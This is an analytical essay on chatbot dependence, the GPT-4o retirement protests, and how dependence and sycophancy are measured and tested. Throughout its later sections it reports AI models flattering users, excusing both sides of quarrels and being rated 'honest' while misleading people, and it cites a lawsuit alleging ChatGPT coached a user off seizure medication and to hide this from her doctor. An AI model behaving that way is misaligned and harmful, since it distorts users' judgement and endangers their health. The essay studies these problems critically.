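In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) make the most developed case that institutions treat chatbot users unjustly. They presume that adults are competent to interpret their own experience, so an institution that wants to override someone's account should state its grounds, show that they are sufficient and remain open to correction. They say that companies, regulators and clinicians skip these steps and assume from the start that people who relate to an AI socially are confused. When a user disagrees, the disagreement then seems to confirm the assumption. Bye and Kuhlmann call this "converting testimony into symptom".

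Bye and Kuhlmann also describe a loop in which warnings make users hide what they do and product design makes long, continuous conversations harder to sustain. Such conversations become rarer or less visible, and institutions then cite their absence as evidence that they were abnormal. They don't claim that chatbots are conscious, and they accept that some people suffer exploitation, dependency and worsening delusions. They object that institutions are too quick to count the harm of believing users and ignore the harm of wrongly dismissing them.

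There is some evidence that users censor themselves. New Chinese rules that forbid AI services to foster emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and at least two large platforms removed the companions that users had created. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, reports that protesters publicly denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their digital intellectual property, but in interviews, users talked about love. One of them, a restaurant owner whom 姜 calls Cheng Yu, had told nobody about her companion. This supports Bye and Kuhlmann, but it also weakens a common defence of devoted users, because if stigma leads people to deny dependence, their denials are weaker evidence that they aren't dependent.

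The retirement of GPT-4o is a less convincing example than Bye and Kuhlmann suggest. They say the response turned users' accounts into evidence of dangerous dependency, but they cite a journalist and a group of academics for this, not OpenAI or a regulator. OpenAI didn't give dependency as a reason for the final retirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* also notes that an earlier user backlash, in August 2025, got the model partly restored within 24 hours. Bye and Kuhlmann could fairly answer that a company can give in to angry customers without believing their accounts of their lives.

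A more basic difficulty is deciding what the presumption of competence covers. Bye and Kuhlmann say users are often uniquely placed to provide evidence on whether their use is productive support or harmful dependency. Users can certainly provide some of that evidence, but they can only guess how they would have fared without the model.

Institutions can also reply that they must set defaults for millions of strangers before anyone can assess them individually. Bye and Kuhlmann answer with a useful distinction between warning people about a product and correcting how they interpret their own experience. A company can test the claim "This model tends to agree with you," and a user can act on it. Telling a user "The connection you feel isn't real" requires much better grounds, which a developer rarely has.

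Bye and Kuhlmann are less persuasive when they argue that a company which designs a product to bring people back has no standing to call the returning user ill. The company's hypocrisy is a good reason to distrust it, but the user may still be unwell. Their theory could also become hard to refute, because they attribute gaps in the evidence from users to a system that silences those users. They do propose ways to test it, including direct measures of self-censorship and long-term studies comparing chatbots with and without continuity between conversations. If users did no better with continuity, the claim that institutions are taking away something valuable would be much weaker.

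### Protest, silence and insight

The critic Terre treated the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence that the model had harmed its supporters. Protest could be weak evidence of dependence. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 users are dependent, and that 30% of dependent users and 10% of the others protest when a model disappears. Then 15 dependent users and 95 others would protest, so about 14% of protesters would be dependent, compared with 5% of all users. The other 86% of protesters would simply mind losing the model.

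In this example, 35 of the 890 silent users are dependent, or about 4%, so silence slightly lowers the chance that a user is dependent. Protest can be evidence of dependence only if silence is evidence against it. The real rates are unknown, and if dependent users protest no more often than everyone else, a protest isn't evidence of dependence.

Human Line's founder, Etienne Brisson, told the Wall Street Journal that many people are "still in their delusion", according to The Decoder. He is probably right, since people with delusions don't usually recognise them. But identifying such a person requires finding a false belief that the person holds against clear evidence, and disagreeing with Brisson about chatbots isn't enough. 量子位 quotes a supporter of the campaign who wrote on X that waiting for GPT-4o was not stubbornness, delusion or illness, but either a well or an unwell person could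 have written that post.

Psychiatrists have faced this problem for much longer. They call a patient's awareness of being ill "insight", and people with psychosis often lack it. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David divided insight into recognising that one has an illness, recognising unusual experiences as symptoms of it, and accepting treatment. The last part is the most open to abuse, since a patient who refuses a drug because of its side effects can appear to lack insight when he only disagrees with his doctor.

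Good psychiatric practice requires evidence apart from a patient's denial to doubt that denial. In *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) describe a depressed man in an emergency department who says he hasn't tried to kill himself. They doubt him because he has a nearly toxic level of a painkiller in his blood and marks around his neck. If a patient claimed to be Elon Musk's adult son, they would call his relatives and read his records, which could prove him right.

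Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023) reply in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists* that such checks can fail. In one published case, clinicians wrongly dismissed a woman's fears about her husband as delusional, partly on his word. Kious and colleagues find the mistake understandable because she did have psychosis. The case also shows that a relative is an independent check only if he has nothing at stake, and a husband who resents his wife's evenings with a chatbot has something at stake. Kidd and colleagues want to keep doctors from treating everything a diagnosed patient says as a symptom, though they don't want doctors to believe everything either. On either view, defending GPT-4o doesn't by itself show that someone is dependent on it.

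The concept of insight also applies only after a doctor has found an illness. Nobody has examined the campaigners, so saying that they lack insight assumes, rather than shows, that they are ill.

### Approval that would be there either way

The strongest version of the worry about devoted users is that training partly rewards whatever people approve of, so we would expect a user to approve of the model whether or not it is good for her. This worry doesn't depend on users being ill or foolish. Her approval is weak evidence of benefit in the same way that a restaurant's popularity is weak evidence that its food is healthy. Experiments on how users rate sycophantic answers and an Anthropic study of disempowerment give this worry some support.

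A devoted user may also use the model to think about whether she should be using it. Nielsen and Osler point out that other people correct our view of the world because they have their own perspectives, whereas a chatbot's replies tend to follow the user's lead. After an hour of discussion, she may feel that she has tested her opinion when the model has mostly repeated it.

Evidence could still refute this argument, because it treats her approval as uninformative, not as proof of harm. It also applies to people who are happy with newer models, and to OpenAI's staff when they judge their own product. To tell whether a model helps a user or mainly pleases her, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion of it.

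| Evidence | If the model helps her | If it mainly pleases her |
|---|---|---|
| Records of sleep, work and contact with friends | They improve along with her ratings | They stay the same or get worse while her ratings rise |
| Her choice between unlabelled answers | She prefers a correct answer that is less flattering | She prefers the flattering answer even when it is wrong |
| Her opinion after several weeks without the model | She can still name what it did for her | She struggles to name anything except how it felt |
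| A friend who doesn't know about the chatbot | The friend has noticed an improvement | The friend has noticed nothing, or a decline |

No single row is conclusive. Her sleep might improve because a noisy neighbour moved out, and someone who misses the model badly may exaggerate what it did for her. The same model can also help her with her work and flatter her about her marriage. But if most of the evidence fell in one column for most of the users studied, the other reading would be hard to defend.

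Adaptive preferences raise a different doubt. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term for wishes people adjust to fit what they can get, like the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who had come to accept severe deprivation. Cheng Yu ran a short-staffed hotpot restaurant and often worked until almost one in the morning, then messaged her AI companion that she had finally finished. Her hands were so cracked that she wore gloves, and she sometimes wondered how she could hold anyone's hand. If a woman in her position said she preferred an AI to a human partner, a critic might suspect she had given up on finding a human one.

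The critic could be right about how she came to want the companion, but that isn't a reason to take it away. Bye and Kuhlmann write that for some users the alternative to AI is silence, and losing the companion doesn't reduce anyone's working hours. We can find out whether a preference is adaptive by giving the person better options and seeing if she changes her mind.

### What users are experts in

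Campaigners sometimes claim expertise because they have used GPT-4o every day for a year or more. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a way to judge such claims. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise", because being a layperson doesn't make anyone an expert, but they argue that some people without qualifications become experts through experience. They call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise, and the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it interactional expertise.

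Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl disaster. Government scientists understood radioactivity, but their advice ignored how sheep graze, which the farmers knew. The farmers' knowledge was real but limited to farming. Similarly, regular users of GPT-4o noticed for themselves when ChatGPT began switching models in September 2025.

Many technical experts couldn't have done this. Willison, an experienced software developer who uses ChatGPT mainly for research and coding, wrote that emotional nuance was "not a characteristic I would know how to test". OpenAI relies on similar knowledge in its "vibe checks", when staff spend time with a new model before launch. Devoted users might be good at this work, and a developer could test that by asking them to identify models from unlabelled conversations.

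Estimating how many people a model harms is a separate skill from knowing the model well. Users can learn it, just as some ME/CFS patients learned enough to help reanalyse the PACE trial. Other researchers could check those patients' calculations instead of taking them on trust.

Another reason not to defer to lived experience on general questions is that people with similar experiences disagree. Allan Brooks and the #keep4o campaigners all have long experience of ChatGPT, but they disagree about whether it is safe, so nobody can defer to both. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò adds that people who defer to whoever is present in a discussion tend to forget those who never got to join it. In this dispute, those missing include people who have died and users who have lost interest in the subject.

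Accusations of injustice can also shut down reasonable inquiry. Byrne (2020), in *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, discusses a family doctor who hesitated to diagnose ME/CFS in case the label became a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Other scholars had taken this hesitation as a sign of prejudice. Byrne argues that the doctor may have been thinking carefully about how a diagnosis changes people, and that assuming otherwise stereotypes doctors. Devoted users who fear what the word "dependence" will do to them have much the same worry as that doctor.

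### What each side stands to gain

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to ask for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claim false. It also makes statements that go against that interest more credible.

OpenAI has conflicting interests. Lawsuits give it a reason to be cautious with users and to admit little in public. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued the company over her death. They allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop her medication quickly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor (Cara 2026, *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*). That case concerns medical advice, not dependence, but it adds to the legal pressure. Revenue gives OpenAI a reason to be less cautious, since people who love a model keep paying for it.

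The cost of running the models is easier to overlook. A chatbot has to process the earlier conversation again each time the user writes. If every message adds the same amount of text and the system saves none of its earlier work, a conversation of 200 messages needs about four times as much processing as one of 100. Providers do save some of that work, but Bye and Kuhlmann note that the saved copies expire within minutes, so they help little when a user comes back every evening. 梁 (2026), in *赛博义父终于扛不住了*, describes heavy users of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, who consume far more than their subscriptions pay for while the company is short of computing power and preparing to go public.

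Conversation needs less computing than programming, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI loses money on GPT-4o's devoted users. If it does, advising them to take breaks and keep chats short would save the company money as well as protect people. OpenAI could answer suspicions about its motive by publishing evidence that the advice works.

Clinicians have interests too. Some advise AI companies or take their research money, a newly recognised disorder can attract grants, and chatbots compete with therapists for some clients. These interests make it more telling that the psychiatrist John Torous saw no wave of "AI psychosis" at his clinic. Still, it would be unfair to assume that clinicians who worry about chatbots are protecting their income, or that users who defend chatbots are ill.

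The campaigners want their model back, and some have built friendships and a public reputation around the claim that it is good for people, so their evidence is strongest where readers can check it. In #keep4o 社群's *全球社群指控 OpenAI 違背公眾信任*, the Chinese version of their press release, they write that Sam Altman answered "yes" on a livestream in October 2025 when a user asked whether adults would get older models back without rerouting. They give the timestamp. They also claim that he calculated the answer to stop subscribers from leaving, but they have no special knowledge of what he was thinking.

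### One user's statement, claim by claim

Suppose a user called Marta posts this: "GPT-4o understands me better than anyone. Since I started talking to it my anxiety has gone and I'm back at work. It was 4o that did it, not my therapist. There are thousands of us, and OpenAI should give it back."

| What Marta claims | How much her word is worth | What could confirm or override it |
|---|---|---|
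| She feels understood | Almost everything | Her own messages from the time |
| The model understands her better than anyone does | Not much, because this is about the model and her friends as well as her | Whether it predicts her choices, or spots her mistakes, better than a close friend |
| Her anxiety has gone | A great deal | The same questionnaire before and after, or her doctor's notes |
| She is back at work | A fair amount | Payslips |
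| GPT-4o caused this and therapy didn't | Little, beyond when each began | A comparison of similar people with and without the model |
| Thousands of people are like her | Nothing beyond the people she has met | A random sample of users |
| OpenAI should bring the model back | As much as the word of anyone else the decision affects | Evidence about harm to others, costs and alternatives |

A critic can show that therapy probably helped Marta without showing that she is still anxious. If a campaigner produces her payslips, they show that she is working, but not what OpenAI should do about other users. If the payslips instead showed that she had never gone back to work, a researcher could reasonably trust her less about her anxiety too, because she had got something wrong. The same would be true of a user who had never heard of #keep4o.

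## Measuring sycophancy and dependence

A questionnaire could help confirm that Marta's anxiety has gone, because psychologists have spent decades checking that anxiety questionnaires measure anxiety. Dependence on a chatbot is harder to measure. A good measure has to distinguish someone who loves a model from someone whose life is falling apart because of it, though both may use it for hours, think about it often and miss it when it is unavailable.

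Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Psychologists have three practical tests for it. Two people who apply the measure to the same case should usually reach the same conclusion, high scorers should differ from people who are merely enthusiastic, and high scores should predict later problems. The best-known measures of dependence on chatbots have not passed all three.

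### Dependence scales

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* lists at least seven questionnaires, each supported by only a few studies. Many are based on addiction research. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, has 11 items adapted from the criteria for internet gaming disorder, including preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and conflict.

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) avoided the addiction model in their dependence scale, *LLM-D12*, because people may turn to a chatbot for efficiency or comfort without anything being wrong. They developed it with 526 people in the UK, who rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6. Six of the final twelve statements, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", concern "instrumental dependency". The other six, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion",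 concern "relationship dependency".

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, gave a translation of the scale to 386 people in Spain. Answers within each half of the scale were consistent with one another, and a two-dimensional model fitted the data much better than a one-dimensional model. These results show that each half measures something, but not that what it measures is harmful. None of the twelve items covers lost sleep, lost income, quarrels or failed attempts to cut down. The closest items cover losing track of time and feeling less need to talk to other people.

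LLM-D12 therefore measures reliance more than damage, despite its name. Yankouskaya and colleagues largely accept this, writing that dependency on a model does not necessarily indicate dysfunction. But someone else could report a high score as evidence of harm. High scores may also be uncommon. Tran and colleagues included only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, yet the average answer to every item was on the "disagree" side of the scale.

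The total score can also mislead. The scoring instructions in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) call for adding the two halves. A programmer with the highest possible score on the instrumental half and the lowest possible score on the relationship half gets 42 out of 72, the same total as a lonely man with the opposite pattern. Researchers should report the halves separately.

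### Telling addiction from enthusiasm

Researchers who study computer games faced this problem twenty years ago. In *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, Charlton and Danforth (2007) surveyed 442 players of an online role-playing game and applied factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. If the usual signs of addiction all reflected one condition, they should have formed one group.

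Players' behaviors and feelings formed two groups. Charlton and Danforth treated the first group as the core signs of addiction: conflict, withdrawal symptoms, relapse after trying to stop, and letting the game crowd out other activities. The second group contained thinking about the game a lot, wanting to play more and more, and feeling a buzz from playing. They called this high engagement and did not consider it a disorder.

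A follow-up study from the University of Bolton, *Refining criteria for computer-related addictions*, supported the distinction between addiction and engagement. In it, players with higher addiction scores tended to be less agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable, while engagement scores had little relation to personality.

High engagement isn't proof of safety, though. Charlton and Danforth also found a pattern of answers suggesting that signs of engagement appear before core signs. A single survey can't establish an order in time, but if they are right, some happy enthusiasts will later develop core signs, and an engagement score can't identify which ones.

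In a more recent study of social media, *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) gave the two most popular scales of problematic use to 2,761 adolescents in Spain. Core signs were linked to more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Thinking about social media a lot and wanting more of it were linked to less of all three, and to higher self-esteem. Adding all the signs into one score, as researchers usually do, therefore combines answers linked to worse well-being with answers linked to better well-being.

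Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues counted using social media to change one's mood as a core sign of addiction, but earlier researchers disagreed about how to classify it. This matters for chatbots because many devoted users say they talk to a model to feel better. Researchers who use a scale that counts this as addiction are taking a side in the dispute before they collect any data.

Ciudad-Fernández also co-wrote the main critique of "ChatGPT addiction", *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025). The three psychologists counted at least four scales for measuring such an addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. They argued that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that existing research did not provide it. They also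 warned of unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. Billieux had earlier defended the gaming disorder diagnosis against a similar objection, so he doesn't reject behavioural addictions in general.

The critique is a good reason not to use the label yet, but it doesn't show that nobody has the problem. Members of the forums for quitting chatbots describe impaired control in some detail. Scales that don't distinguish their experience from ordinary enthusiasm make the problem harder to study.

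Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mix attachment with damage in *Frictionless Love*. They borrowed six signs of addiction to look for in Reddit posts about AI companions, and relabelled one of them, tolerance (the need for more and more), as "attachment to chatbot". Affection can then count as a sign of addiction by definition. Yet in their results, strong attachment was typical of romantic companions, while disruption to daily life came up more often with chatbots acting as a coach or guardian. They inferred the signs from what people chose to post, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is another reason to measure attachment and damage separately.

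### Addicted to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) tested the usual methods on something that almost everyone considers healthy. They reworded items from four published scales about Facebook or social media to be about friends. One item, quoted in the magazine The Psychologist, changed from "spent more time on Facebook than initially intended" to "spent more time with friends than I initially intended". The finished questionnaire had 37 statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

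The team recruited through 11 British universities, and 807 adults completed the questionnaire. They also answered questions about their personality and willingness to take risks, and reported spending an average of 18 hours with friends in the past week.

The questionnaire did well on the checks that designers of addiction scales normally use, and a researcher who wanted to announce a new disorder could have presented the results as validation. The answers formed three groups: thinking about friends, disruption to the rest of life, and seeing friends to relieve bad moods. When 313 people answered again four weeks later, their scores were similar, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86. People with higher scores spent more time with their friends and were more willing to take risks with their health.

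Satchell and colleagues then counted how many people would be classified as addicted to their friends. Under a common rule for social media scales, a person counts as addicted if they score 3 or more on over half of the items, although 3 means only "neither agree nor disagree". That rule classified 558 people (69%) as addicted. Applied to the same answers, a stricter rule that requires at least 3 on every item identified five people (0.62%), less than a hundredth as many.

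The study was satire, and the team did not want anyone to diagnose friend addiction. Statements about thinking of friends had an average score of 3.34, while those about disruption averaged 2.37, on the "disagree" side of the scale. Many people seem to have qualified as addicts because they cared about their friends, with little sign that friendship was damaging their lives.

The finding shows that a scale can give stable, plausible results without measuring a disorder. It doesn't show that addiction to social media or chatbots is imaginary. Someone could reword an alcohol questionnaire to be about tea and find thousands of tea addicts, and alcoholism would still exist.

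The same substitution works on LLM-D12. Many happily married people would agree that they share details of their private life with their husband, feel less alone because of him, and ask for his support with decisions they could make themselves. Unlike a husband, an AI is a product that a company can withdraw with 15 days' notice. That is a reason to worry about relying on a company, but it isn't evidence that the person doing so is unwell.

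### Predicting later trouble

A scale that measures harm should help predict who will be worse off in six months, but few researchers have checked whether existing scales do. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use that they found in a July 2025 search. Almost all were surveys, most of them taken at a single point in time, and more than half recruited university students. The studies' names for what they measured were also unreliable. One study of "reliance" was about emotional bonding, and one of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating.

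Several studies linked compulsive use to depression and loneliness. But a single survey can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots or become lonelier by using them, nor whether a high score for compulsive use comes before any trouble.

A better test would follow people over time. Researchers could give them the scale in January, record their sleep, work and friendships, and record these again in July. They should then compare high and low scorers who started in a similar state and used the model for similar numbers of hours. If the high scorers lost more sleep, work or friendships, the scale would be detecting something beyond heavy use. If hours of use predicted the losses equally well, a usage log could replace the questionnaire. If high scorers did no worse than anyone else, nobody should call a high score a warning sign. A scale could pass this test even if chatbots caused none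 of the losses, because a high score might be an early sign of depression.

### How often clinicians agree

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians who judged whether a model's reply was desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That sounds respectable, but two people who judge at random will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, which Wu used to check the coding of posts, corrects for this:

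kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each clinician approves half of the replies. By chance, both will approve 25% of them and both will reject another 25%, so they will agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 71%, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.42. If each clinician instead approves 80% of the replies, they will agree on 68% by chance (64% where both approve and 4% where both reject), and the corrected figure for the same 71% is only 0.09.

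| Observed agreement | Kappa if verdicts split 50/50 | Kappa if verdicts split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The clinicians' agreement could therefore be moderate or barely better than chance. OpenAI described it as "fair" but did not give the split of verdicts, which readers would need to calculate kappa. Kappa can understate agreement when most verdicts go the same way, so a value of 0.09 wouldn't prove that the clinicians were guessing. OpenAI had also chosen difficult conversations, where experts are more likely to disagree.

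A bigger limitation is that these clinicians judged replies rather than users. OpenAI gave no figure for how often two clinicians agree that a particular user is unhealthily attached, which is the judgement that matters most to the person being labelled. Nguyen and colleagues did have coders judge users' messages. The coders agreed well on most behaviours but least on compulsively returning to the chatbot, which is probably the behaviour closest to addiction. Clinicians can also agree and be wrong, as when most psychiatrists considered homosexuality a disorder.

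### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose OpenAI wanted to find the 0.15% of weekly users who, by its estimate, show heightened attachment, and built a detector that caught 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These error rates are assumptions, and probably generous ones for something that experts find hard to judge. Among a million weekly users, the results would be:

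| | Heightened attachment | No heightened attachment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged people, about 12%, would be true cases. The detector classifies most people correctly, but unattached users outnumber attached ones by more than 600 to one, so even a 1% error rate among unattached users produces far more false alarms than true cases. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests for rare diseases.

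If ChatGPT restricted every flagged user, contacted their families or told them that they were dependent, it would misjudge seven in eight of them. Fewer than one in eight would be harmed by their use, because the correctly flagged users are those who are attached, and many of them may have lost nothing. If one attached user in ten was losing sleep, work or friends, and nobody else was, only about one flagged user in 84 would be harmed. A reminder to take a break might be acceptable at that rate because it would barely inconvenience the other 83. Treating flagged users as patients would need much better evidence.

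A second check would help. If the company asked flagged users about their attachment, using questions with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 55% of those still flagged would be true cases. This works only if the questions don't repeat the detector's mistakes. A second program reading the same conversations might make the same errors, such as mistaking a novelist's love scenes for a confession of attachment.

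Detectors can look better in research than they would be in practice. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs on sets of messages in which one in five showed the behaviour, and warned against treating the results as estimates of precision when the behaviour occurs at its natural rate.

The 0.15% figure has the same weakness, because it comes from an imperfect detector. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, and the detector wrongly flags one unattached user in a thousand, the true share is about 0.06%. If the detector instead raises no false alarms but misses two thirds of real cases, the true share is 0.45%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares represent roughly 450,000 and 3.6 million people. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on its estimates, but it has not published the error rates needed to correct them.

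### What sycophancy tests count

Tests of sycophancy need only a model's answers, but the main ones measure different things. SycEval counts how often a model gives in to users on factual questions. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers "social sycophancy", which it defines as excessively protecting a user's "face", the image a person wants to present to others. Part of the benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. In SpiralBench, one model plays the user in a long conversation with the model being tested, and another rates the tested model's replies.

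| What the test counts | How testers look for it | Could a good answer count as sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way on facts (SycEval) | The user disputes an answer to a question with a known solution | No, if the original answer was right |
| Validation (*ELEPHANT*) | A judging model checks whether the reply affirms someone whom Reddit readers blamed | Yes, if it accepts the feeling and criticises the conduct |
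| Indirectness (*ELEPHANT*) | The judge checks whether the reply softens its criticism | Yes, if the point is still clear |
| Framing (*ELEPHANT*) | The judge checks whether the reply accepts the writer's account of the situation | Sometimes, if the account is fair |
| Moral sycophancy (*ELEPHANT*) | The model hears the same quarrel from each side and excuses both people | Rarely, though sometimes neither person is to blame |
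| Overt praise (SpiralBench) | The judge rates the intensity of praise in each reply | Yes, if the praise is deserved |

Like the signs of high engagement in gamers, validation and indirectness often accompany the problem but can also be harmless. Excusing both sides of a quarrel is closer to a core sign, because the model has usually contradicted itself to please whoever is asking.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that the SycEval and ELEPHANT tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's announcement of a less sycophantic model unless the company names the test.

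Results also depend on whether researchers use a model through its API or its website. Klem and Peters sent the same posts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek both ways, collecting 57,000 replies. Replies from the websites were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.6 times as high, but DeepSeek excused both sides of a quarrel in 43% of cases on its website and 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters used GPT-4o for the judgements that needed a model. That is an awkward choice if GPT-4o is itself too approving, although two people also scored a sample of replies without knowing which model had written them.

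This is a problem for most existing research. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies, 96% of which worked mainly through the API. The problem matters particularly for GPT-4o, because most of the campaigners knew the model through ChatGPT. Klem and Peters also describe an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, which used SpiralBench to compare ChatGPT with the API. Praise from GPT-4o had an average intensity of 1.66 in ChatGPT and 1.98 through the API, on a scale where the strongest praise scored 3. GPT-5 averaged about 0.78 in both. These results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 is less sycophantic, at least for open praise in the 14 scenarios tested. They don't show whether GPT-4o gave way on facts more often.

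Users' judgements don't seem to match the benchmarks very well. *ELEPHANT* also examined preference datasets, which record the answers people preferred and which developers use for training, and found that they reward the behaviours it counts as sycophantic. These choices alone can't show whether people missed the flattery, noticed it and liked it, or were right that a gentle answer was better, in which case the benchmark is wrong.

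These tests depend on known answers, Reddit voters or a judging model, and none uses the opinion of the person who asked for advice. Researchers could show users several replies to their own questions and ask them to rate separately how flattering, accurate and pleasant each one is. If users recognised the flattery and still preferred it, they would learn nothing new from a warning that the model flatters people. If they didn't recognise it, their approval would be weaker evidence that the model is honest with them.

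### What a compliance score measures

ChatGPT's score on emotional reliance rose from about 51% to 98% in the October 2025 test. The score is the share of replies in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows, so it measures how closely ChatGPT's replies follow the company's own definition of a good reply.

The size of the improvement also partly reflects the design of the test. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August model was likely to score poorly. A later model would probably score higher on those cases even if it were little better overall.

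OpenAI found that clinicians judged 42% fewer replies undesirable from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The automated scores imply that failures fell by about 95%, but they compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The clinicians' figure is more relevant to anyone comparing the new model with GPT-4o.

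Even a perfect score would not measure how the model's replies affect users. Suppose Ruth, the widow who talks to a model every evening, tells it that she prefers it to people, and it encourages her to call a friend. The reply complies with the policy whether she calls her daughter, feels rebuked and stops writing, or has nobody to call. The score is useful for checking whether OpenAI has trained the model to behave as it promised.

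## Testing whether sycophancy and dependence do harm

To find out whether a model's behaviour harms people, researchers have to change it for some users but not others, then compare how the two groups fare. If they assign the versions at random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the model rather than to differences between the people who would choose each version.

Sycophancy suits this method because researchers can make a chatbot flatter half of the participants. Dependence is harder to study because researchers can't assign people to be dependent. They can assign people a chatbot with features that might cause dependence, such as a warm personality, but people decide for themselves how much they use it and what they give up for it. The evidence on sycophancy is therefore stronger than the evidence on dependence, and evidence about one can't replace evidence about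 the other.

### Flattery in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels posted on Reddit. Readers there had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the writer's conduct or criticised it. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

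Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares those who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
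| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| The participant's own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about invented ones. The team also read participants' messages to the other person and found that 75% of participants who had received the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the team did not check whether participants reconciled with the other person.

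In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. But people were assigned a chatbot at random, so the extra confidence came from the chatbot and not from the facts of the quarrel, which is a good reason to call the effect a distortion.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. They tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of each difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. The team also measured the effects straight after a single conversation, so they may fade within a day. A 2025 preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, says the researchers chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, in which opinions are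 probably easier to shift.

One result supports the devoted users' case. In the first experiment, endorsing people's conduct made them feel more right and less willing to make amends, while a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to either. This supports the distinction between warmth and sycophancy, which is central to much of the defence of GPT-4o. However, one written reply is only a brief exposure to warmth, and the experiment didn't test whether training a model to be warmer also makes it more sycophantic.

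Participants rated the answers of the version that misled them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Each person saw only one version and so couldn't compare the two, but these comments suggest that many didn't notice the flattery. A user's sincere belief that her model is honest with her is therefore weak evidence that it is.

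The experiments measured whether people trusted the chatbot and intended to return to it, not dependence, despite the paper's title. Trust and an intention to return are signs of future reliance, but people also trust and return to good doctors. The results also don't show that devoted users are more affected than others. The effects held after the team controlled for age, personality and attitudes to AI, so someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and asks it one question about her brother may be just as exposed.

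*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in Science written in response, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between how developers train models and how people behave. It does not report a replication. A finding this important needs one, preferably with a neutral condition and a second interview a month later.

### Approval at the time and regret later

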